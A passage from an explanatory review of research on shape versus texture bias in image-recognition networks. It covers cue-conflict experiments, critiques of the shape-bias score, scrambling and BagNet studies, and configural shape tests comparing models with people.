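In a control experiment, ten other people were told to ignore the texture and click on the shape. Their answers were almost the same as those given under the neutral instructions, which suggests that people go by shape without being asked. Another ten were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture. They still gave many shape answers, and Gavrikov and colleagues put their shape bias at about 70%. So the human score depends somewhat on the instructions, but people find it very hard to ignore an object's shape.

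Geirhos and colleagues also tested pasted images, in case their results were a product of style transfer. They made these by filling the 160 silhouettes with their 48 textures, each rotated to ten angles. The 32 people they tested again preferred shape. The networks preferred texture less strongly than they had on the repainted images, possibly because a pasted image has a sharp contour against plain white, whereas style transfer can blur the contour into a textured background. Geirhos and colleagues consider the pasted images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less clearly.

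### Scores of newer models

Networks that learned from labelled photographs in the usual way still score low. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, give 20 to 40% as the typical range. Vision transformers and models that learned from captions often score higher, as these results from Gavrikov and colleagues show:

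| Model | Training | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 22.3% | 67.3% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet labels | 28.6% | 65.8% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | A larger set of ImageNet labels first | 45.4% | 63.7% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | Pictures with captions | 20.8% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with a large transformer (ViT-L/14) | Pictures with captions | 59.8% | 83.8% |
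| The same kind of CLIP transformer, trained further on ImageNet | Captions, then ImageNet labels | 32.1% | 82.8% |

CLIP is a vision-language model that classifies an image by choosing the category name that fits it best. The convolutional version scored about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, despite having learned from captions. The transformer version preferred shape, but its score fell by almost half after further training on ImageNet labels. It still matched either the shape or the texture about as often as before, so it had mostly switched from shape to texture rather than become much worse at recognising the pictures. A network's score therefore depends on how it learned to produce its labels as well as on its architecture.

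Kim and colleagues found something similar in 2026 when they tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on unlabeled images. They left each network unchanged and trained only a final step to produce ImageNet labels. All three DINOv2 models had a statistically significant preference for shape on the cue-conflict images. Two of the three OpenCLIP models did not differ significantly from an even split between shape and texture, and the third was only just significantly different.

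Gavrikov and colleagues also tested vision-language models that answer in words. They showed each image with the 16 categories as lettered options and asked, "Which option best describes the image?" Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, so these models chose shape more often than texture, but much less often than people do. The images were also easier for them than for the older networks. On average, 78.9% of the answers matched one of the cues, and all 19 models failed on only six of the 1,200 images.

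When the researchers asked for a short description instead and matched it to the nearest category, the average shape bias rose slightly, from 61.6% to 63.9%, for the models that could do both tasks. Fewer answers matched the shape or the texture, because many descriptions were too general to identify any object. Refusals also reduce the number of scored answers. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model, refused to answer for 131 of the 1,280 images, which did not affect its shape bias.

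The wording of the question can change the score. The researchers used a language model to search for prompts that would push the answers of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, towards shape or texture, and reached scores from 49% to 72%. The share of answers matching either cue barely changed. No prompt made the model abandon either cue altogether, and models were generally easier to push towards texture than towards shape. The search used the test images themselves, so this range may not carry over to other image sets.

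In the three models whose answer probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues examined, nearly all the probability went to a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable options included both the shape label and the texture label for only 17.7% of the images. However, the vision-language models' shape bias differed from that of their own image encoders by up to 9.5 points in either direction, which suggests that the encoders still pass on information about both cues and the language model selects one.

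These vision-language models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Lu and colleagues reused their scores for a comparison in 2025. The highest scores in that comparison came from a much smaller model, a ResNet-50 that the team trained on pictures altered to imitate a child's developing sight. The pictures were blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless at first, and became clearer during training. With 1.5 million training images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34%, and the version most strongly tuned for shape reached 90%. Another version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the ordinary ResNet-50 (65.0% against 63.0%). These scores are medians across the 16 shape categories, so small differences from other researchers' figures mean little.

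Two papers add to the evidence that newer models use shape more. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce pictures, prefer shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. The preference varied considerably between objects, so an average across the 16 categories can conceal some in which a model mostly follows texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead tested whether the internal values of transformers distinguish an object from its background. For several models, randomising the textures made no difference to the results. This shows that the models hold information about shape, but not whether they would choose a shape label over a texture label, because the test did not involve naming objects.

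### Children and macaques

Children already show a strong preference for shape on these images. Lu and colleagues cite an average shape preference of 88% for children aged four to six, compared with about 96% for adults. The best networks now score within the range of young children on this measure, but that does not prove they recognise shapes the way children do.

Macaques behaved less consistently. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two object categories, using ordinary photographs from ten categories, then tested them on the images of Geirhos and colleagues. When shape and texture agreed, the animals were right 80 to 89% of the time, depending on the shape. When the two conflicted, accuracy varied widely with the pairing, falling to 14% for an elephant shape with a chair texture. Guessing would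 give about 50%, so the monkeys usually chose against the shape for that pairing.

Recordings from the animals' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area essential for recognising objects, partly matched the pattern of their mistakes (consistency 0.36). The study tested two animals and was reported in a conference abstract, and training them on a two-choice task with photographs may have affected whether they relied on shape or texture. Still, it suggests that a biological visual system can also rely on texture in these images, and that how often it does so depends on which shape and texture are combined.

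## What the shape-bias score leaves out

Because the shape-bias score leaves out answers that match neither cue, it can be the same for a strong network and a much weaker one. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture, and another that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. Both have a shape bias of 80%.

Researchers have also objected to the cue-conflict images themselves, the short list of permitted answers and the way people gave theirs.

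### Preference and sensitivity

The shape-bias score measures cue preference but leaves out cue sensitivity, which is how often a model gives the right label when only one cue is informative. A network that barely recognises outlines can still prefer shape if it is even worse at recognising textures. Its shape bias can therefore rise only because its texture recognition got worse.

This happens in practice. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained several copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and altered about half of the training pictures in a different way for each copy. Alongside the shape bias, they reported how many of all the cue-conflict images each copy classified by shape and by texture:

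| Change to the training pictures | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Quarter and half turns | 19.4% | 10.8% | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| Sobel filtering | 24.8% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |

Sobel filtering, which turns a photograph into something like an edge map, raised the score by 5.3 points. Shape answers rose by only 1.1 points, while texture answers fell by 9.5, mostly replaced by labels that matched neither cue. The loss of texture answers alone would have raised the score to 23.1%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The copy trained with random noise lost just as many texture answers but gained 5.5 points of shape answers, so its higher score is better evidence that it recognised more shapes. The copy trained on rotated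 pictures gave fewer answers of both kinds and kept almost the same score.

### What the "texture" contains

Style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour from the second photograph along with its texture, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. One of their examples is a boat repainted with a chair texture. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to the colour of the chairs or to local shape, such as the form of a chair leg, but the test counts the answer as a preference for texture.

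Kim and colleagues looked for this kind of leak in networks trained on ImageNet by comparing the networks' results for each category in the cue-conflict images with their results on silhouettes and edge maps. The shape results mainly followed the edge maps, and the texture results were also correlated with the silhouettes and edge maps. If repainting separated the two cues cleanly, the shape results should follow both and the texture results neither. The results suggest that the "shape" in these images is largely local contour and that the "texture" includes some shape. The evidence is indirect, because some categories may be easy to recognise in any kind of picture.

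Style transfer also does not control how visible each cue is. Kim and colleagues show images in which elephant skin hides a keyboard and a clock texture hides a bear. Geirhos and colleagues checked that the networks could classify the original photographs, but only before mixing them. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, the participants named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. People in the original experiment may therefore have sometimes chosen the shape only because they could not recognize the texture.

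### Texture in the background

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so a picture of a cat with elephant skin contains a lot of skin and only one cat outline. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether this imbalance affects the score.

One study began by training small convolutional networks on artificial pictures that combined simple shapes, textures and colours, then showing them combinations that pointed to two different answers. The networks tended to follow whichever feature filled more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preference. When the sizes were balanced, the networks had no strong preference for shape, texture or colour. Preference for a feature also fell when that feature varied more from picture to picture, or was missing from some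 of the training pictures of its category.

Wolff and Wolff then altered the images of Geirhos and colleagues and classified them with an ordinary ResNet-50, which they did not retrain. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two follow from them by multiplication:

| Version of the images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers, share of all images | Texture answers, share of all images |
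|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object shrunk to 50% | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object shrunk to 25% | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

Covering the background with white raised the shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%. The share of answers matching either cue stayed about the same, so the network had mostly switched from texture to shape. When Wolff and Wolff gradually faded the background from white to the original texture, the preference for texture increased in proportion.

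Shrinking the object works in a similar way because it reduces the area of texture proportionally more than the length of the outline. A square 100 pixels wide has 10,000 pixels of texture and a 400-pixel outline, or 25 pixels of texture per pixel of outline. A square half as wide has only 12.5. The last row of the table also shows the weakness of the shape-bias ratio, which rose slightly when the object was shrunk further, although shape answers fell from 50% of the images to 38%.

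Geirhos and colleagues had already tested pasted images with white backgrounds, and the networks still preferred texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside the object, which pasting removes. A white background isn't neutral either, because it makes the outline sharper than in most photographs. So neither the 66.3% nor the 21.4% is the network's true preference.

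Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) got a similar result by another method in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They wanted a test closer to the one that Landau, Smith and Jones gave to children. Each trial used three images: an anchor, one with the same shape but a different texture, and one with the same texture but a different shape. A network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers recorded which of the other two images had numbers closer to the anchor's. Every trial counts because the only possible answers are shape and texture.

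With the original backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in about 2% of trials. As the researchers faded the background to white in steps, every model chose shape more often. Three models, including a CLIP transformer and a network trained on video from a child's head camera, reached 70 to 80%. ResNet-50 ended with only a slight preference for shape.

Some of this increase could be an artefact. An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape in this test. The shape match came from the same photograph as the anchor and was in the same position, so the two images had nearly the same pixels in the same places. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and all the models still chose shape more often than texture. But when they used unfamiliar shapes filled with unfamiliar textures, as in the experiments on children, the models chose shape less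 often, and some preferred texture when the shapes were large.

### Sixteen permitted answers

Tartaglini and colleagues explain how the scoring reduces ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test. It averages the probabilities of the labels in each category, such as "Indian elephant" and "African elephant", and leaves out labels that belong to none of the 16. The category with the highest average counts as the network's answer.

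Counting only the labels included in the test can credit a network with an answer it didn't give. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network's three most probable labels for a picture of a cat are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. The network's answer is "rabbit", but a test that doesn't include rabbits records "cat", which may then count as evidence that the network used the cat's shape.

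Averaging the probabilities within each category can also change the answer. Suppose a network gives 60% probability to "beagle", 0% to every other dog breed and 2% to "Indian elephant". If the "dog" category contains 120 breeds, its average is 0.5%. The average for the two elephant classes is 1%, so the test records "elephant". Adding the probabilities instead, as Burgert and colleagues do in their own experiments, would give "dog".

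Kim and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained convolutional networks and found that, with all 1,000 labels available, an average of 4% of first choices matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. With the restricted list, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list. The effect varies a great deal between networks. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the restricted list raised the score only from 19% to 22%.

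The short list suits a comparison with people, who chose from only 16 icons, but the full list better shows which cue determines a network's answers in ordinary use.

### The icons people clicked on

The human score of 95.9% may also be too high. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking icons that looked much like silhouettes of the objects. Tartaglini and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people may have noticed both the cat and the elephant skin, been unsure which to report, and chosen the cat because its icon matched what they saw. Burgert and colleagues repeated the objection in 2025 and used buttons with written category names in their own experiment, but it had no images with conflicting cues. Neither team tested whether written names would change people's answers to the original images.

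People still gave many shape answers when Geirhos and colleagues told them to click on the texture, and this is the best evidence on whether the icons influenced their choices. These people used the same icons, so the result doesn't rule out an influence. But if the icons had only swayed people who recognised both the shape and the texture, a clear instruction should have reversed their choice. The difficulty of naming the textures is probably a better explanation for many of the shape answers. The icons are unlikely to account for the whole gap between the shape-bias scores of 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

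### REFINED-BIAS, a proposed replacement

Kim and colleagues designed a test, REFINED-BIAS, which measures sensitivity to shape and to texture on separate images. It has 20 categories, each based on ImageNet labels. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 photographs, for a total of 6,000, about five times the number of cue-conflict images.

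To make a shape image, software separates the object from its background, blurs the surface to remove texture, and draws the remaining contours as a white-on-black edge map. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, so that none includes the outline, and rearranges them without visible grid lines. The researchers then removed images that came out badly, though they report that their conclusions were the same without this step.

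The score uses the position of the correct label when a network ranks all 1,000 labels. If the correct label for image $i$ has rank $r_i$, the mean reciprocal rank over $N$ images is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose a network ranks the correct label first for one shape image, second for another and 100th for a third. Its shape sensitivity is the mean of the reciprocal ranks, (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Top-1 accuracy would be 33%, with the second and third images counted equally as errors. The mean rank would be about 34, almost entirely because of the third image.

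Kim and colleagues calculate this score separately for the shape images and the texture images. They also calculate a preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. The preference is still a ratio, but anyone using the test can see the two numbers it is calculated from.

The researchers tested 66 people on the new REFINED-BIAS images and 22 on the older cue-conflict images. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much people agreed. Kappa is 1 if everyone gives the same answers and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict.

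| Measure | New shape images | New texture images | Shape in cue-conflict images | Texture in cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| People's accuracy | 99% | 87% | 78% | 42% |
| Average top-1 accuracy of convolutional networks, all labels | 46% | 63% | 4% | 21% |

People and networks both recognise the new images much more easily. However, the comparison favours the new test, because its images have only one cue instead of two conflicting ones. On the old images, a network's first choice can match only one cue, so the network accuracies of 4% and 21% could not both have been high.

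The sensitivity scores are also as expected for networks whose limits are known in advance. The BagNet restricted to squares of 9 by 9 pixels cannot process a whole outline, and it scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture.

The new test can show changes that the shape bias hides. In adversarial training, for example, a network learns from pictures with tiny changes designed to mislead it. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way with comparatively large changes. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 74%, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its shape sensitivity was lower (0.43 compared with 0.56), and so was its texture sensitivity (0.50 compared with 0.57). Storing a network's numbers with less and less precision also raised the shape bias while lowering both sensitivities.

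Kim and colleagues attribute the high shape bias of adversarially trained networks to a fault in the old test. But a network can become worse at recognising contours and still follow shape when shape and texture conflict. Kim and colleagues themselves draw this distinction between sensitivity and preference.

They also argue that their test is more reliable because it gives the expected results. Four types of training meant to encourage the use of shape all significantly increased shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, while two of them made no significant difference on the cue-conflict images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a test is supposed to find out, among other things, whether this training makes networks use shape more.

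The expected results also depended on the choice of categories. When the researchers used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four types of training had a significant effect, but adversarial training, which they had expected to make no difference, did. They conclude that a reliable measurement requires distinctive categories. But many of the things classifiers must recognise are not distinctive in this way. A cat has both a recognisable outline and recognisable fur, and a high score on hourglasses and strawberries is weak evidence of which one a network uses for cats.

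The test uses different categories for each cue, which changes what "preference" means. The shape score comes from clocks and hourglasses, and the texture score from strawberries and coral. A network could have a higher shape score because it learned clocks better than coral, for reasons unrelated to either cue. No image in the test has conflicting cues, so the ratio compares the network's sensitivity to each cue and does not show which one it would follow if they disagreed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more categories would help, that their texture images retain some impression of shape, and that line drawings may not capture three-dimensional form.

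### What remains of the original result

Geirhos and colleagues' basic finding still stands. People and ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave very different answers to the same images. People also preferred shape whether the texture covered the background or stayed inside a silhouette, but the ResNet-50 that Wolff and Wolff tested changed from mostly texture answers to mostly shape answers when only the background changed. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have difficulty separating an object from its surroundings. That would be a difference from human sight, but "texture bias" would be a misleading name for it.

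The size of the difference is much less certain. The same ResNet-50's shape bias ranged from 21% to 89% depending on the background and the size of the object, and textures that people could not identify may have inflated the human score. A figure such as 22% therefore applies only to a particular network, set of images and list of answers.

The results do not show that networks ignore shape. When the background was white, ResNet-50 followed the shape in about 44% of all images without further training. Hermann and colleagues could also extract more shape information from the later layers of a convolutional network than its answers reflected, so some of that information is lost or outweighed before the network chooses a label.

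Burgert and colleagues go further, arguing from an experiment that removes one cue at a time that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The shape answers on white backgrounds cannot settle whether this is true, because a cat on a white background has clearly visible ears as well as a clear outline, and a network could be using either.

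## Scrambled images and the arrangement of parts

Scrambling can show whether a network recognises a cat by its whole outline or only by its ears. If an experimenter moves the ears to the bottom of the picture and the tail to the middle, each part keeps its local shape, but the global shape is lost. A network that relies only on the ears should still classify the image as a cat.

### What each kind of scrambling keeps

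A patch shuffle cuts a picture into squares and reorders them, so the size of the squares determines which parts of the picture stay intact. Many classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so a 2 by 2 grid gives squares 112 pixels wide. A cat that fills a quarter of the photograph may lie entirely inside one square, so the shuffle moves the cat without scrambling it. In a 4 by 4 grid the squares are 56 pixels wide, enough to hold a face or a paw. In a 16 by 16 grid they are 14 pixels wide and show little more than fur.

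An experimenter can rearrange a silhouette by cutting the object into its parts and joining them differently. There is no background to get mixed in, and each part stays mostly whole, but the test works only with silhouettes the network already recognises.

The third method synthesises a new texture from a photograph. Style transfer can do this if the program omits the content term and matches only the Gram matrices. The result has the cat's fur and the sofa's fabric in new places. It has no cuts, but the experimenter has less control over the size of the surviving pieces, which depends on the network layers the program matches.

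| Operation | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffle, coarse grid | Texture, colour, background, many whole parts | The arrangement of large regions |
| Patch shuffle, fine grid | Texture, colour | Outline, and the form of most parts |
| Rearranged silhouette parts | The local shape of each part | The arrangement of the parts |
| Synthesised texture | Texture, colour | Outline, and the position of everything |

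### What a patch shuffle adds by accident

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling an image's patches puts pieces of the object next to pieces of the background and creates false edges at the cuts.

The false edges grow with the strength of the shuffle. An $n$ by $n$ grid on a picture $W$ pixels wide has $2(n-1)$ cuts, each $W$ pixels long. For a picture 224 pixels wide, that gives:

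| Grid | Width of each square | Total length of the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 112 pixels | 448 pixels |
| 4 by 4 | 56 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
| 8 by 8 | 28 pixels | 3,136 pixels |
| 16 by 16 | 14 pixels | 6,720 pixels |

A finer grid removes more of the outline but also adds more false edges, so either could explain a drop in accuracy. The cuts also go through ears and paws, so shuffling damages the parts as well as their arrangement. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) developed a different method because of these two problems, in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*.

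Jiang and colleagues replaced the patch shuffle with grid distortion, which shifts the points of a grid and stretches the picture smoothly between them. This avoids cuts and keeps the cat's ears next to its face, but the contours of the ears bend along with the rest of the outline. Because grid distortion disturbs local and global shape together, it cannot show which of them a network needs.

### Silhouettes with their parts rearranged

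After their earlier silhouette tests, Baker and colleagues suspected that networks use short pieces of contour and ignore the overall form. Their fifth experiment tested this by changing the overall form while keeping the pieces, and by changing the pieces while keeping the overall form.

They used six silhouettes for which VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five. Two came from their original 40 and four were new. For the first part of the experiment, they rearranged each object's parts in a way that kept most of the local edges but made the outline no longer match the object. Ten students saw the six rearranged silhouettes among 24 intact silhouettes of other objects. Each picture appeared for one second, and the students wrote down what it was. The students then repeated the test with no time limit.

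For the second part, Baker and colleagues kept the overall shape of the same six objects but gave them a sawtooth edge. Ten other students took the same tests.

| Object | People, parts rearranged, one second | People, parts rearranged, no limit | VGG-19 top five, parts rearranged | People, jagged edge, one second | VGG-19 top five, jagged edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 40% | 60% | correct | 100% | wrong |
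| Hammer | 10% | 0% | correct | 100% | wrong |
| Microphone | 40% | 30% | correct | 90% | wrong |
| Warplane | 20% | 20% | correct | 90% | wrong |
| Shirt | 20% | 30% | wrong | 100% | wrong |
| Violin | 40% | 80% | correct | 70% | wrong |
| Average | 28% | 37% | 5 of 6 | 92% | 0 of 6 |

Rearranging the parts cut people's accuracy to 28%, compared with about 97% on the intact silhouettes. (The results text gives 23%, but the abstract and the per-object figures give 28%.) VGG-19 still had the correct label in its top five for every object except the shirt, one of the six, and its answers for the shirt included "sweatshirt". The jagged edges hardly affected people, but VGG-19 got none of the six objects right, and the correct label's average rank was 96th. Its answers included poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers, probably because a jagged contour looks like curly fur at close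 range.

This is the clearest evidence in the 2018 paper that VGG-19 used local shape, but it is weaker evidence that people and networks differ as much as the table suggests. The students could write anything, and all of them remarked that the rearranged objects were not real examples of their categories. One described the violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". VGG-19 has no label for a broken guitar, so its answer "violin" may reflect much the same information as the student's description. The students also had one answer each, while the network had five.

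An experiment that starts from silhouettes a network recognises will tend to select those the network can recognise by a distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer. Six pictures are also too few to estimate how often VGG-19 would keep its answer when other pictures are scrambled.

The jagged edges removed the original contours and also added a misleading cue that suggested curly dogs. This cue could have outweighed any knowledge VGG-19 had of the overall form, so the network's failure on these pictures is another case of the latency problem.

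### What an unchanged label shows

If a network gives an image the same label after scrambling, the arrangement of parts was not necessary for that label. The network may still be able to use the arrangement, and may even have used it to label the original image.

Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "dog". Fur gives "cat" 3 points, the correct arrangement of ears, face and tail adds 2, and the general look of the animal gives "dog" 1 point. On the intact photograph, the scores are 5 and 1, and the probability of "cat" is 98%. Shuffling the image removes the 2 points for arrangement, so the scores are 3 and 1, and the probability is still 88%. The label stays the same even though 2 of the original 5 points came from the arrangement. If the fur suggested neither animal, those 2 points would decide the answer.

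VGG-19's probabilities follow this pattern to some extent. Baker and colleagues report that the correct label was on average 2.26 times as probable for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones. So something in the intact outlines helped the network, even where its top five labels still included the right answer. It could have been the overall shape or just the local edges, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge that rearranging damaged.

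A changed label is also hard to interpret, because the change could come from the lost arrangement, the false edges, the damaged parts or the unfamiliar look of the whole picture. BagNets are useful here because their design prevents them from using the arrangement of distant parts.

### Networks limited to small patches

Brendel and Bethge published BagNets in 2019. They took the design of ResNet-50 and reduced the size of most of its filters, so that each value in the last layer depends on only a small patch of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes the evidence for every label in each patch separately, then averages over all the patches:

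$$s_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} e_{im}$$

where $e_{im}$ is the evidence for label $i$ in patch $m$, and $M$ is the number of patches. If three patches with fur, an ear and a cushion give "cat" 6, 2 and 1 points, the score for "cat" is 3, whichever order they come in. The name refers to this, since a bag holds things in no particular order.

Geirhos and colleagues' figures showed that BagNets reach a high top-5 accuracy on ImageNet even with such small patches. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), by Doshi, Fel and colleagues, reports accuracy on the stricter top-1 measure as 61.3% for patches of 33 by 33 pixels, which each cover about 2% of the picture, and 41.4% for patches of 9 by 9.

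These results show that most ImageNet photographs contain enough local evidence to identify the label, but they do not show that ordinary networks work like BagNets. ResNet-50 makes about half as many top-5 errors as the best BagNet, possibly because it uses global shape or simply because it uses larger patches. The two networks could also classify the same image correctly for different reasons.

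BagNets also show how much damage the cuts in a patch shuffle can do. When a picture 224 pixels wide is cut into a 4 by 4 grid, a patch 33 pixels wide has 192 possible horizontal positions, and in 96 of them it falls inside a single column of squares. The same is true vertically, so only a quarter of all possible patches avoid the cuts. The rest contain false edges and parts of more than one square, so a BagNet could lose accuracy in this test even though it never used the arrangement of parts. With patches 9 pixels wide, about 79% avoid the cuts. Researchers could include BagNets as a control in patch-shuffle tests to estimate how much of the loss comes from the cuts.

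### Scrambling inside the network

Farahat and colleagues scrambled a network's internal values instead of cutting up its input pictures. They first trained convolutional networks whose last layer, as in a BagNet, could respond only to windows of a set size. The windows were 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, and the largest covered the whole picture. They then fixed each of these base networks and trained a second network on top of it to combine its outputs from across the picture. Because the base network had already processed the intact picture, scrambling its outputs disturbed the arrangement of the parts without damaging the parts or adding edges.

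The researchers did this with three sets of pictures: 75,471 hand-drawn sketches, 37,322 photographs of animals, and ImageNet. When they scrambled the base network's outputs at test time, accuracy fell a lot on the sketches, moderately on ImageNet and only a little on the animal photographs. The drop was largest for base networks with small windows. Scrambling only neighbouring outputs reduced accuracy much less, so the drop came mainly from losing the large-scale arrangement.

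Sensitivity to scrambling also varied among ImageNet categories. With windows of 11 pixels, the score fell to 5% of its original value for the most sensitive category and to 91% for the least sensitive. Scrambling hardly affected categories with a characteristic surface, such as brain coral, zebra and rapeseed, but recognition of water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts depended on the arrangement of parts. An average over all 1,000 categories would hide these differences, and a test on zebras alone would suggest that a network does not use arrangement.

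The experiment shows that convolutional networks can learn to use the arrangement of parts, which the silhouette experiment had left open. It does not show how much an ordinary network does so. The second network had to compensate for a base network that could not relate distant parts, so using the arrangement was more useful to it than to a network that can learn to recognise larger pieces directly.

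Another test in the same paper examined how large these pieces need to be. The researchers took a picture that a network classified correctly, cropped it to three-quarters of its width and height from each corner, and kept cropping as long as the label stayed correct. The network whose windows covered the whole picture could often classify smaller crops correctly than the network with 11-pixel windows could. In one case, a zebra's face or stripes were enough. Even for sketches, windows larger than 47 by 47 pixels, or about 4% of the picture, added little accuracy. Farahat and colleagues conclude that these networks learn shape at an intermediate scale, larger than a tuft of fur but much smaller than the whole animal.

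### Relations that networks fail to learn

Baker and Kellman's group suspected that convolutional networks have a general difficulty with relations. In one of their experiments, networks that had learned to distinguish squares from circles tended to classify squares with sides made of small curved pieces as circles, and circles made of small corners as squares. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 gave broadly similar results.

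Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, went on to test three relations that people notice with little effort:

- whether two shapes in a picture are the same or different
- whether a dot lies inside or outside a closed figure
- whether the polygon with a red dot in it has more sides than the other polygon

The experiments used AlexNet and ResNet-50 models already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on each relation. In one version, only the final layer could change, so the network had to rely on what it had learned from photographs. In the other, every layer could change. Comparing the two versions separates relations that the network already represents from those it could learn.

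For the first relation, the researchers made 20 wavy shapes and generated 20,000 pictures from them, half with two copies of one shape and half with two different shapes. When only its final layer was trained, AlexNet was right on 54.4% of the pictures held back from training, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The abstract gives 82.2% for this condition but describes the learning as slight. Networks that did learn the task performed near chance on new kinds of shape.

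The other relations gave similar results. AlexNet could not learn to tell whether the dot was inside the figure when only its final layer was trained. When all layers were trained, accuracy reached 74%, and about 66% on two new kinds of figure, but follow-up tests suggested that the network was using some other cue. Networks learned to compare polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance on polygons with six to ten. People learned all three relations from a few examples and easily applied them to new pictures.

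These tests concern relations between separate shapes, or between a shape and a dot, and recognising a cat requires neither kind of relation. A network could learn that a cat's ears are above its face and still fail to count the sides of a polygon. Both networks are old convolutional designs, so the results are weak evidence about the transformers that came later.

According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder (2022) cut silhouettes of whole objects in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves, then tested whether networks already trained to classify photographs were sensitive to the change. According to their paper's title, deep learning models fail to capture this sensitivity to the arrangement of parts in human shape perception. Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing, and that plain black figures can hide subtle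 differences in arrangement.

### Two animals from the same squares

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of the parts. They made pairs of pictures, each pair from the same 16 squares. For example, the squares show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, a program that generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by a written description. Each pair took four steps:

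1. The model predicts which noise to remove to turn the picture into a wolf.
2. The program puts the 16 squares into the second order, and the model predicts which noise to remove to turn this version into an elephant.
3. The program puts the second prediction back into the first order, combines it with the first prediction and removes some of the noise.
4. It repeats these steps until the picture is clear in both orders.

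The descriptions asked for a painting of the animal in simple black paint on a grey background, so that texture and colour would provide few clues. There were nine animals and 72 pairs.

The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the network labels both pictures correctly:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures right}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A network that looks only at the individual squares and ignores their order will give the same answer to both pictures of a pair. It can be right on half of the pictures, for example by answering "wolf" for both pictures in the wolf and elephant pair, but it will score 0% because it never gets both pictures of a pair right. Random guessing among nine animals would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

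Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Some of the results were:

| Model | Training | Both pictures right | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% | 56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Unlabelled pictures | 61.1% | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.6% | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% | 12 |
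| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 5.5% | 4 |
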